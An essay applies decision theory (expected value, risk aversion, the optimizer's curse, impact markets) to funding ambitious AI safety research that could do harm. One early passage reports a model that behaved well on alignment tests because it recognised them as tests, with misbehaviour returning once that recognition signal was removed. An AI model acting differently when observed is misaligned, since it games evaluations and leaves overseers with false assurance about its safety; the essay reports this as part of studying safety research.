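# Ambitious AI safety research that can do harm, and the unilateralist's curse

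## Risk neutrality and the assumption that failed research costs nothing

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their makers never intended. Some researchers test models for dangerous behaviour. Others look for better training methods, or study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Several of the field's funders and career advisers come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They hold that people who want to help others should be willing to back projects that will probably fail, since one large success can make up for many failures.

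That attitude makes sense if a failed project wastes only the time and money spent on it. But some safety projects can do harm, for instance by helping to make AI systems more powerful or by persuading people that an unsafe system is safe. These risks are a reason to reexamine the case for long shots.

### Ambitious and modest projects

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a neural network's internal numbers what computation it carries out, disagree about how ambitious to be. Some want to understand networks completely. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a personal post by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, defends that goal partly by arguing that deep understanding should carry over to future systems quite unlike today's. Progress so far is on a small scale. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads (components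 that move information between words), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. The OpenAI team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that it trained specially to be easy to read. The post concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt on the ground that the point of research is "to make big bets with big payoffs".

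Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned to narrower work. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argued for grounding research in "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks on today's models that give quick feedback and bear on a real safety goal. The team's *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* illustrates this approach with work at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers found the internal signal that went with recognising a test and subtracted it, and misbehaviour returned to roughly 8%. They did not need to understand the whole network to do this, and the result was immediately useful.

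An ambitious project has a small chance of a very large result and a large chance of little or nothing, while a modest one has a good chance of a limited result. They differ in how widely their possible results are spread.

### Expected value, variance and risk neutrality

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, good and bad, each multiplied by its probability. Variance measures how far the results lie from the expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from it, weighted by the same probabilities. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures this spread in the same units as the results.

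Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* has a convenient example. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until recently, compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. The safe grant has a variance of zero. For the gamble the sum is:

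0.9 × (0 − 500)² + 0.1 × (5,000 − 500)² = 2,250,000

This gives a standard deviation of 1,500 deaths, three times the expected value itself. The gamble is a high-variance project.

A risk-neutral funder ranks options by expected value alone and so has no preference between the two grants. A risk-averse funder takes the safe one, and would switch to the gamble only if its average were higher than 500. A risk-neutral funder gives the gamble neither a bonus nor a penalty for its variance, so risk neutrality is not a taste for risk. Such a funder prefers a long shot only when its average is higher.

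### Why altruists might be risk neutral

The usual argument contrasts spending on oneself with spending on others. Each extra dollar people spend on themselves buys a little less wellbeing than the one before. Carl Shulman applied this to careers in 2012 in *Salary or startup?*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. He imagined a software engineer at Google who is tempted to start a company. A tenth pair of shoes adds very little to the engineer's life, but his tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child.

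Shulman took his figures from a study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward of American start-ups with venture capital. In about two thirds of the companies, the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million, but the average founding team made $9.2 million because a few very large successes raised the average. For founders who care only about their own consumption, a standard allowance for risk aversion cuts the value of that gamble by more than 90%. Founders who plan to give the money away don't need to make that allowance, as long as their donations are small relative to the cause. For them, a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000 is about as good as donating $1,000 for certain.

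The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) made the same point about animals, writing that sparing ten of them from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor does not feel ten times as pleased. He added that the argument is never completely true, because charities use up their best opportunities and hire their best people first, and good projects are hard to find in large numbers. So he guessed that $1 billion in his own hands would be worth only about 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million.

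80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* turns this reasoning into general advice. Helping two people is twice as good as helping one, so a 10% chance of saving 200 lives (20 in expectation) is better than a 90% chance of saving 10 (9 in expectation). In fields such as research, the most successful people account for a large share of the total impact, so most of the expected value of entering the field comes from the unlikely case of great success. People who aim high also learn whether they are capable of more than they thought. Finally, long shots tend to be neglected because the people who back them can be punished for failure and get little reward for success. An official who funds five failures in a row, for example, may lose the job even if every one was a good bet, and gains little if the sixth succeeds.

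The article says that "some risk aversion is still appropriate", particularly about resources. Giving up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million seems reasonable to 80,000 Hours, but giving up a certain $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion does not obviously seem so. The larger gamble only breaks even in expected dollars, so any diminishing returns count against it. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* is stricter. It says people should be close to risk neutral about resources only when they are small players in their cause and their luck is not correlated with everyone else's.

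These limits all concern how much good an extra dollar can do. *Be more ambitious* treats harm separately and far more cautiously. It advises readers to "limit downsides, then target upsides". They should first list their options, consider what the worst 10% of scenarios would look like for each, and modify or drop any option that might do serious damage to themselves or the world. They should then pick the option with the best upside. 80,000 Hours says the argument for focusing on upsides works only where the potential to make things better is a lot higher than the potential to make them worse.

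80,000 Hours gave this warning more prominence after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was indicted in the US. The organisation had once presented him as a good example of earning money in order to donate it. In a summary of the changes, it said that it now puts more emphasis on seeking upsides only after limiting downsides, "for both yourself and the world". This is no longer strictly risk-neutral, because a risk-neutral person would weigh the possible harm against the possible benefits, whereas the revised advice generally rejects a potentially harmful option without weighing the two.

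### Hits-based giving

Funders also make a version of this argument. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the returns, and said that Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. The standard example of a hit is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved around a billion people from starvation. A portfolio with one such grant and many failures would still look excellent.

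Karnofsky briefly considered grants that do harm. Because exact probabilities are seldom available, Open Philanthropy would approximate expected value by considering a best and a worst "plausible case", the worst being the damage a project could do if it were misguided. The worst case would indicate how cautiously to proceed and how much effort to put into finding counterarguments, but the essay sets no limit on how bad it may be. Karnofsky thought that people convinced of their own contrarian ideas had done a great deal of harm by abandoning ordinary ethics, and he ruled out deception and coercion. But a researcher can publish something dangerous without using either.

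Readers seem to have remembered that grants can fail but forgotten the worst case. Later in 2016, Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* summarised the approach as one in which 90% of grants have "zero impact" and the rest make up for them.

The funder's current statement is more guarded. Coefficient Giving says that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, such as a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its own goal. It says it aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable. But its examples of disappointing grants on the same page are all cases of too little good: malaria research that has not yet saved lives, pandemic legislation that was never funded, and scientific projects that finished without advancing their field. Perhaps none of the funder's grants did harm, or perhaps harm is harder to trace to a grant than a missed target is.

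### The floor at zero

All of these illustrations rest on the unstated assumption that, at worst, a project leaves the world as it would have been without it. The failed grant accomplishes nothing, the failed rescue saves no one, and the lowest band in the table of start-up payoffs begins at zero dollars.

The definition of expected value does not treat failure as harmless. 80,000 Hours opens its explanation of the idea with a free beer that has a 1% chance of containing poison, which nobody should drink. Assuming that failure does no harm can make long shots look better than they are. A reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Expected value*, compares two drugs. One works in 60% of cases, gives a year of healthy life when it works and has no effect otherwise, so it is worth 0.6 years on average. The other works in 40% of cases and gives two years, but takes away half a year when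 it fails. Anyone who assumed that failure was harmless would value the second drug at 0.8 years and choose it. With the harm counted, it is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 years, so the first drug is better. Both calculations are risk neutral and differ only in whether they include the harm from failure.

Whether a failed project can do harm depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* says that someone who writes a novel no publisher wants has wasted some time, but attempts to improve the world can leave it worse than if nobody had tried. The article considers global health relatively safe and says that policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest area it recommends. The advice to drop harmful options is hard to apply in such an area, because few options may be free of risk. The article acknowledges this and offers ways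 to reduce risks that can't be eliminated. For donors, the forum user simon argues in *When the downside is limited and the upside is not* that variance is welcome when losses are small and bounded, which favours uncertain health projects that are unlikely to hurt anyone. He finds it harder to say the same of AI safety research, because it might lead to more dangerous AI.

Technical safety work can have negative value in four main ways. The first is capabilities spillover, in which safety research makes AI systems more powerful or brings them sooner. For example, the discovery of "induction heads", a mechanism inside language models, led to better designs for another type of model, which *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts as a success for interpretability. Research can also produce dangerous findings, meaning true information that helps someone do harm once it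 spreads. Experiments can cause accidents, for example when researchers give a model dangerous abilities in order to study them and then lose control of it. Finally, research can create false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not support and that changes what people do. This might have happened if Anthropic had taken its 0% result at face value.

People in the field know about at least some of these dangers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists capability gains and dual use (the use of the same knowledge for good and bad ends) among the risks of its own subject. The possibility of such harms doesn't establish how often they occur or how large they are. But it does mean that a wide spread of results may include a harmful tail, the unlikely outcomes in which a project leaves the world much worse than if nobody had done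 it. A funder therefore can't value a long shot by its successes alone.

A further problem arises even if every researcher counts the harms honestly. Many people judge similar projects independently, their estimates differ, and for some projects everyone bears the consequences if just one person goes ahead. That person will tend to be the one who most overrates the project, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse. Hits-based giving encourages the conditions in which this can happen. Karnofsky preferred a world in which individuals pursue ideas that excite them to one in which people reach consensus first, since compromise seldom produces an extraordinary success. Overoptimists in the world he preferred waste only their own resources if the worst result is zero, and occasionally one of them turns out to be right, but other people also suffer from their mistakes if a project can do serious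 harm.

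## Expected value when a project can leave the world worse off

Imagine a safety project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, an 85% chance of changing nothing and a 5% chance of doing 150 units of harm. A unit could stand for a number of lives or for a small change in the probability of a catastrophe. The project's expected value is:

0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 0 + 0.05 × (−150) = 10 − 7.5 = 2.5

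A funder who assumes that failure does no harm calculates an expected value of 10 units instead, and would wrongly prefer the project to a safe grant worth 5 units.

### How the chance of harm decides the result

If the chance of success stays at 10% and the chance of harm is p, the expected value is 10 − 150p, which is zero when p is about 6.7%. The project is worth 7 units if p is 2%, and −5 if p is 10%. So the funder needs to know whether the chance of harm is nearer 5% or 7%, and few people can estimate it that precisely in a field with a short history.

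Past projects give a funder limited evidence about the chance of harm. If the true chance is 10%, projects of this kind are bad on average, but a funder who has backed 20 of them still has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of having seen no harm. The funder would need results from nearly 700 similar projects for the gap between 5% and 6.7% to be twice the standard error (the typical error in a rate calculated from a sample). Those results would be hard to collect in AI safety, because the harm may arrive years later through other people's work, and nobody observes what would have happened without the project.

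The funder may also be unsure about the chance of harm. A risk-neutral funder should then use the average of the possible figures, weighted by their probabilities, which can be very different from the most likely figure. Suppose the funder thinks the chance of harm is probably 2%, but sees a 30% chance that it is 20%. The average is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, which gives the project an expected value of −1.1. Using only the most likely figure would give +7.

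By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 2% adds 4.5 units of expected value. To gain as much without it, the researchers would have to raise the chance of success from 10% to 14.5%, which may be much harder.

### When a wide spread of results is an advantage

Even to a risk-neutral funder, variance becomes valuable if someone can keep the gains and avoid the losses.

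Take a type of project whose value follows a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) with a mean of −1. On average, such a project makes the world slightly worse. Now suppose that someone can replace every negative result with zero. The expected value becomes:

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

Here μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of that variable's bell curve at x. When σ = 1, the formula gives −0.16 + 0.24 = 0.08. When σ = 3, it gives −0.37 + 1.13 = 0.76, so the wider spread makes the project look about nine times as good.

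Without the floor, the expected value is −1 in both cases. Tripling the standard deviation raises the average contribution of the good results by 0.68, but it lowers that of the bad results by the same amount, and the calculation with the floor leaves out this loss.

Some people have a limit on how much they can lose. Shareholders in a limited company, for example, can lose only what they paid for their shares, but people who live downstream of the company's factory have no such protection. The world as a whole has such a limit only if someone can stop a project before it does damage.

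Suppose the researchers in the opening example first run a pilot study that detects 80% of the harmful cases in time to abandon them. The chance of harm falls to 1%, and the expected value rises from 2.5 to 8.5. If the pilot also leads them to abandon 20% of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected value is 6.5. In general, if a pilot leads researchers to abandon a share d of the harmful projects and a share f of those that would have succeeded, the expected value is 10(1 − f) − 7.5(1 − d). Leaving aside the resources it uses, the pilot is worth running whenever f is less than three quarters of d.

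For this to work, the warning has to come before the damage, stopping has to prevent the damage, and somebody has to be willing to stop. StickyMinds, a trade site for software professionals, describes the ability to stop projects early as a way of managing quality while taking risks. But it says that projects that should be stopped continue more often than they stop, for psychological, social and cultural reasons. Its rule of thumb is that organisations which don't expect to stop about a fifth of their projects may be taking too few chances. That advice concerns commercial software, where carrying on too long mainly wastes effort. A research team that has spent two years on a method may find it just as hard to stop, with more at stake.

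Some steps also remove the option of stopping. A team can limit the harm from an experiment by abandoning it halfway through, but it can't take a method back from people who have already read about it. It makes sense to explore widely while stopping is still possible, then make a separate decision just before the step that nobody can undo. That decision should use the full distribution of results, including harms the team could previously have avoided by stopping.

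### Whether large benefits imply large harms

The opening example put the harm at 150 units, but a real project could do far more damage. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few projects to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm.

They state this in terms of heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of a result falls only slowly as the result becomes more extreme. Under a normal distribution, a result ten standard deviations above the mean practically never happens. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of the result only divides its probability by a fixed number, such as four. Kokotajlo and Oprea's Heavy Tail Hypothesis is that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a substantial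 part of all the good that altruists do. Hits-based giving depends on something like this being true.

Effective altruists have supported the hypothesis with striking examples, systematic studies of cost-effectiveness and the observation that the "market" for doing good is inefficient. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that each argument also applies to harm. For instance, if donors often fail to direct money to the best projects, they may also fail to withdraw it from the worst.

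Because projects can do harm, nobody can judge a type of project by its best example, an approximation that the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had suggested. Suppose that of 100 projects, 90 small ones do 1 unit of good each, four large ones do 100 units of good each, and six large ones do 100 units of harm each. The total is 90 + 400 − 600 = −110, an average of −1.1 per project, even though 94 of the 100 do good. The possibility of harm also means that preventing someone else's very harmful project can itself be a hit.

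Kokotajlo and Oprea add three arguments of their own for a heavy harmful tail. One, the crowding-out argument, is that a person who takes up a goal large enough to count as a hit may discourage someone more competent from pursuing it. If the more competent person would have succeeded and the first person fails, the loss is as large as the success would have been.

This is a sound reason to expect some very large losses, but their probability depends on the new team's chance of reaching the goal, a better team's chance, and the chance that the new team keeps the better one away. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 units and these chances are 10%, 40% and 30%. The expected value of the new team's effort is 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.30 × 0.40) = −20. If the chance of keeping the better team away is only 10%, the expected value is +60. Crowding out is less likely for the neglected goals that hits-based funders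 look for, because fewer people are waiting to pursue them. The argument also leaves out direct damage, such as an accident, which could be much larger than the benefit the team hoped for.

The data-generating argument starts from the fact that effectiveness is usually estimated by multiplying many quantities together. The benefit of handing out bed nets, for example, depends on how many nets arrive, how many people sleep under them and how much each net reduces the risk of malaria. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. A product of many independent positive factors therefore tends towards a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that the distribution of effectiveness is at least this heavy-tailed.

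The product of positive factors is always positive, so a log-normal distribution has no negative values. Multiplication explains why results vary so much in size, but not whether any of them are harmful. Outcomes can be harmful only if at least one factor can be negative.

When the value of a research project is a product of several factors, one of them can often be negative. For example, the effect of a safety technique might be the number of developers who adopt it, times how much it changes their systems, times how much that change reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The last factor is negative if the technique makes developers overconfident. Wide adoption then multiplies the harm, just as it would have multiplied the benefit.

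A weaker version of the argument therefore holds. Whatever makes a project far-reaching also makes its mistakes far-reaching, but it doesn't make harm probable. If 5% of projects do harm, and whether a project does harm is independent of the size of its effect, then harms of any given size are a nineteenth as likely as benefits of that size. The average effect is still 90% of what it would be if every project did good. It turns negative only if harm is more likely than benefit, or if the largest projects are also the most likely to do harm, as they were among the 100 projects above.

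Finally, the burden-of-proof argument concerns what people should believe before they look into a project. Kokotajlo and Oprea say that someone with no specific evidence should be uncertain across many orders of magnitude, in both directions. On this view, people who claim that a project can't do great harm need evidence.

That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes without checking that the worst case is zero. But ignorance doesn't show that harm is as likely as benefit. The people behind a project are usually trying to help and know something about how, which gives some reason to expect more good than harm. Complete ignorance would also extend to the effects of doing nothing, or of leaving the field to someone else, so it can't by itself favour caution. In practice the argument is a reason to investigate. A few days spent looking for ways a project could do serious damage may rule most of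 them out, or turn up one that changes the decision.

### Why the most promising project tends to disappoint

Funders have to rely on estimates of a project's value, and they usually back the projects with the highest estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that projects chosen this way turn out worse on average than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. A project usually reaches the top of the list partly because it is good and partly because the analysts overestimated it. The effect is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

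The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a calculation from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence in which every option is worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is about 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 is about 2.

The effect is weaker when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. When that distance was one standard deviation of the error, the simulated analyst chose the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment was 0.54. Their original paper gave this average as 0.22, but they corrected it in 2007 because of a mistake in the simulation. At three standard deviations, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

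The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about what a choice will achieve, and that the choice may still be the best one available. That is right when the estimates are equally reliable and the funder has to choose one of the projects. It can fail when the funder could also do nothing, because the value of doing nothing is zero and needs no estimate. Suppose a funder compares 30 projects that are each really worth −1, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about +3 on average. If the funder acts on it, the world ends up worse off, whichever project it picks.

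Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a judgement about how good projects of this type tend to be, made before looking at the details of any one of them. With normal distributions the calculation is:

corrected value = prior mean + α × (estimate − prior mean)

α = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the error / standard deviation of the prior)²)

Suppose projects of a certain type have a mean value of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates one of them at +4, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. The weight on the estimate, α, is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the corrected value is −1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0, so the project has an even chance of being harmful. If the error had a standard deviation of 1, α would be 0.5 and the corrected value would be 1.5. If it had a standard deviation of 3, the corrected value would be −0.5.

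The correction can also change which project ranks first. A second project with an estimate of only +1.5, but an error of 0.5, has a corrected value of −1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = +1 and beats the first. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box was labeled 50 and held 50 coins. Nine others held 45 coins each, but the reader had used 20-sided dice to add random errors to their labels, and one was labeled 60. Anyone who trusted the labels would choose that box and get 45 coins instead of 50.

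Ambitious research often needs a larger correction than modest research because its value is harder to estimate. But α depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of true values. If the true values of ambitious projects are twice as spread out and the errors are also twice as large, α stays the same. So a funder can't simply mark down every speculative proposal by a fixed amount.

Choosing the prior is harder, as several of Muehlhauser's readers pointed out. If the average project in the example is worth 0 instead of −1, the corrected value is 0.8 and the project is worth doing. So the decision depends on whether projects of this type are slightly harmful on average, and nobody knows the effects of enough safety projects to calculate that. The formula also assumes normal distributions. If the true values have heavier tails than the errors, an extreme estimate is more likely to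 reflect a project of extreme value, so the formula corrects it too much. It corrects too little if the errors have the heavier tails.

The formula also doesn't correct for mistakes that all the estimates share. If every analyst in a field forgets to count capabilities spillover, all the estimates will be too high. Comparing them won't reveal the error, so someone has to check for the missing harm directly.

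### Rewarding success without charging for harm

Even a funder who makes good estimates can encourage harmful projects by paying people in the wrong way. Impact markets are an example. *Impact Markets* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to venture capital for charity. Someone who needs $1 million for a project to end malaria in Senegal sells shares in it, called impact certificates, to investors who hope to make a profit. If the project succeeds, a foundation or another altruistic buyer purchases the certificates from the investors. Buyers pay only for results, and investors pick the promising projects.

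Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, pointed out that the certificates of a disastrous project are worth zero, the same as those of a project that did nothing. Investors gain if a project goes well and lose no more than their stake if it does serious damage, so they may finance one that everyone expects to be harmful on average.

Suppose altruistic buyers in the opening example pay 100 for the certificates of a successful project, with money and good measured in the same units. Before the result is known, the certificates are worth 10 to an investor, however likely the harm is. The table shows how much this can differ from the project's value to the world. The last column adds a rule from the discussion of the post, under which the people behind a project put down collateral, here 50, and lose it if the project proves harmful.

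| Chance of harm | Value to the world | Value to investors | Value to investors with collateral of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | −20 | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary market forces don't correct the price. One comment on the post considers a harmful project with a 10% chance of ending well, in which case its certificates will sell for $1 million, so they are worth $100,000 today. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, would expect to lose money by selling for less than $100,000, because that is the expected sale price.

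To remedy this, the designers of impact markets had already proposed that buyers pay no more than a project's expected value when it started, even if it turned out well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that this would be enough. Every important buyer would have to understand and follow the rule, whereas buying results one likes is easier to explain and more likely to catch on. The price depends on the most generous buyer, so careful buyers can't make up for a careless one. And people who already know that a gamble succeeded tend to overestimate how good a bet it was.

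Collateral works only if it is large enough. With collateral of 50 units, investors in the example still break even when the chance of harm is 20%, three times the 6.7% at which the project becomes bad for the world. The collateral would have to be 150 units for their incentives to match the world's. In the discussion, the person who proposed collateral acknowledged that setting it too high would discourage risky but worthwhile projects. Others suggested compulsory insurance, with independent evaluators deciding afterwards how much harm the insurer must pay for. One of them imagined a project with a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of killing two people. A fair premium would have to cover one expected death, which is twice the expected benefit, so the project would not go ahead. But its founder would have to buy the insurance at the start, and insurers would have to price disasters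 that have never happened, the largest of which no insurer could pay for.

The team building one such market replied that the risks were real and that it had spent most of June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about them. It saw the market as a kind of prize contest, and noted that prizes and financial markets already reward some gambles without penalizing the harm they do. It also expected the market to save funders a lot of work, because if only one project in ten succeeds, funders who pay for successes have a tenth as many projects to evaluate. But that saving is part of the problem, because a funder who examines only the successes never learns what the other nine did. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt concluded that launching impact markets would do more harm than good, but they described this conclusion as not robust. They argued from incentives and gave no example of a harmful project that such a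 market had paid for.

Conventional funders and employers can create the same incentive without certificates. Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Team Playing It Too Safe?* reports research by Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels, who found that a company whose employees avoid ambitious projects can do better by rewarding the successes of risky projects generously and being lenient about the failures. This is sensible where a failure loses the company some time and money. But if a laboratory or grant-maker is equally lenient about harm, its researchers face the same payoffs as the investors in the third column of the table.

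When a project could cause a catastrophe, the funder has to weigh the possible harm before making the grant. Penalising projects that do damage, while forgiving those that achieve nothing, would give researchers a reason to conceal the damage. And no penalty that an individual or a small organisation could pay would come close to the damage from a catastrophe.

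## Whether causing harm should count for more than its expected value

Suppose a journalist asks a researcher for an interview about AI safety. The interview could bring money and talent into the field, but it could also make the subject look like science fiction, or interest powerful people in AI for the wrong reasons. *Good and bad ways to think about downside risks* (Aird, 2020) uses this case to describe four attitudes to the harm a well-meant action might do.

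An unconcerned researcher gives the interview without looking for risks. A harm-avoiding researcher declines after finding any risk, even if the likely benefits are larger. Others check for risks out of a sense of duty, and resent it. Aird expects them to check too lightly and too rarely, because caution feels like an obstacle to the good they want to do. He recommends a pure expected value attitude, which means weighing the benefits and harms against what would happen otherwise. Someone with this attitude can be pleased to discover that a project is harmful, because preventing harm is a way of doing good.

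Weighing the expected benefits and harms doesn't require numbers. Half an hour's thought may be enough for an interview, and most conversations need no such thought. Aird's main objection to harm avoidance is that refusing also has effects, since a journalist who is turned down may interview someone less qualified. When a reader objected that an action's unforeseen effects are more often bad than good, Aird replied that this would be a reason to lower the estimate of the action's expected value, and that one could still decide by that estimate.

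That is a good answer for consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, if they are also risk neutral. But Aird roughly assumes consequentialism, and leaves aside both risk aversion and the idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Either could be a reason to give harm extra weight.

### Aversion to bad outcomes for the world

People who say they are risk averse about doing good may especially want to prevent the world from turning out badly, or to avoid making it worse themselves. These aims are different because the world can turn out badly even if nobody does anything.

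The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory of how to give extra weight to bad outcomes, which Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies to philanthropy. The theory replaces expected value with risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts from the worst possible outcome, which is the least one can get, and adds each possible improvement on it:

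REU = x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)(x₃ − x₂) + …

The outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ run from worst to best, and p₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂. The function r determines how much weight a probability gets. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², less likely improvements are discounted more, which makes a person risk averse.

Take the earlier project worth +2.5 in expectation, with its 10% chance of 100 units of good and 5% chance of 150 units of harm. With r(p) = p² it scores:

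−150 + 0.95² × 150 + 0.10² × 100 = −150 + 135.4 + 1 = −13.6

The harm now has a weight of 9.75%, about twice its probability, and the success has a weight of only 1%, a tenth of its probability. The reduced weight on the success lowers the score slightly more than the extra weight on the harm does. Even with no chance of harm, the project would score only +1.

Buchak holds that rational people can differ in their r, as long as it runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as the probability rises. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, objects that choices about other people's welfare differ from choices about one's own. He argues that people choosing for others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

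Even for someone who accepts Buchak's theory, the score of −13.6 depends on an assumption. It treats the value of the world without the project as fixed. Suppose instead that the world has a 10% chance of being worth 0 and a 90% chance of being worth 200, and that the project does its 100 units of good exactly when the world would have been worth 0. Its harm falls in some of the cases where the world would have been worth 200. Without the project, the world scores 0.9² × 200 = 162. With it, the score is:

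50 + 0.95² × 50 + 0.85² × 100 = 167.4

The project now adds 5.4, more than twice its expected value. If the harm occurred when the world was already worth 0 and the benefit occurred when it was worth 200, the project would again subtract 13.6.

Buchak makes this point about existential risk by comparing three programmes with the same expected value. One steadily adds a little good in normal circumstances, one works like insurance by making a disaster less likely, and one works like a lottery ticket by making a wonderful outcome more likely. A risk-averse person prefers the insurance to the steady programme, and the steady programme to the lottery ticket. Much AI safety research looks like insurance, so risk aversion can be a reason to favour it even when it is unlikely to succeed. But false assurance does its damage when a system is unsafe, which is when further harm matters most.

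Buchak also considers ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unclear. One way to model it is to average the highest and lowest expected values that the evidence allows, giving more weight to the lowest. If the chance of harm in the example could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the expected value could be anywhere from +7 to −5. A person who puts three quarters of the weight on the lower figure values the project at −2. Ambiguity aversion, unlike aversion to bad outcomes, favours Buchak's steady programme over the insurance if the effect of the insurance is harder to estimate.

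### Aversion to having made things worse

Suppose the world will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A project would add 6 in the bad case and subtract 4 in the good one, so the world would be worth 6 for certain, compared with an average of 5 without the project. Someone who wants the world to go well should carry out the project, and a risk-averse person has even more reason to, because it removes the uncertainty. But someone who gives double weight to harm they cause calculates 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 0.5 × 4 = −1 and refuses.

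In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that risk aversion about the difference one makes, relative to doing nothing, is inconsistent with pure benevolence. They define pure benevolence as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better.

One of their arguments uses a coin toss. If the coin lands heads the world is worth 10, and if it lands tails the world is worth 0. Project A adds 10 either way. Project B adds nothing on heads and somewhat more than 20 on tails, say 35. The world then has an even chance of ending up worth 10 or 20 with A, and 10 or 35 with B. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels, which is called stochastic dominance. But B has only an even chance of making any difference, so someone who applied the p² weighting to their own contribution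 would value B at 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 and choose A, which is certain to add 10.

They also argue that risk aversion can lead a group to a result that all its members know is worse. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work, as might happen if two laboratories were testing rival explanations. Together they save four lives whether both choose safe projects or both choose risky ones, but the safe projects also do some harm. People who are sufficiently averse to having saved nobody themselves will still both choose safe projects. Risk-neutral people who share the same values and beliefs can always avoid this.

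Greaves and colleagues leave open that wanting to make a difference oneself is sometimes acceptable. Morality may include more than benevolence, and a person may also want a meaningful life, which is hard to find in a project that probably achieves nothing. But they doubt that people who hope to find meaning by helping others can find it in preferences that make others worse off. They also note that measuring the difference a person makes requires a clear idea of what "doing nothing" would be. A researcher who turns down one project will usually start another, so it may be unclear what to compare their work against.

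This kind of aversion can have large practical effects. Laura Duffy modelled them in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors. She compared a conservative project to reduce existential risk with a risky one, which had a higher expected value but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. When the benefits lasted at least 10,000 years, both projects remained clearly worthwhile under moderate aversion to bad outcomes for the world. Under moderate aversion to making no difference or making things worse, both became worse than doing nothing. Strong ambiguity aversion made the risky project worse than doing nothing but hardly affected the conservative one.

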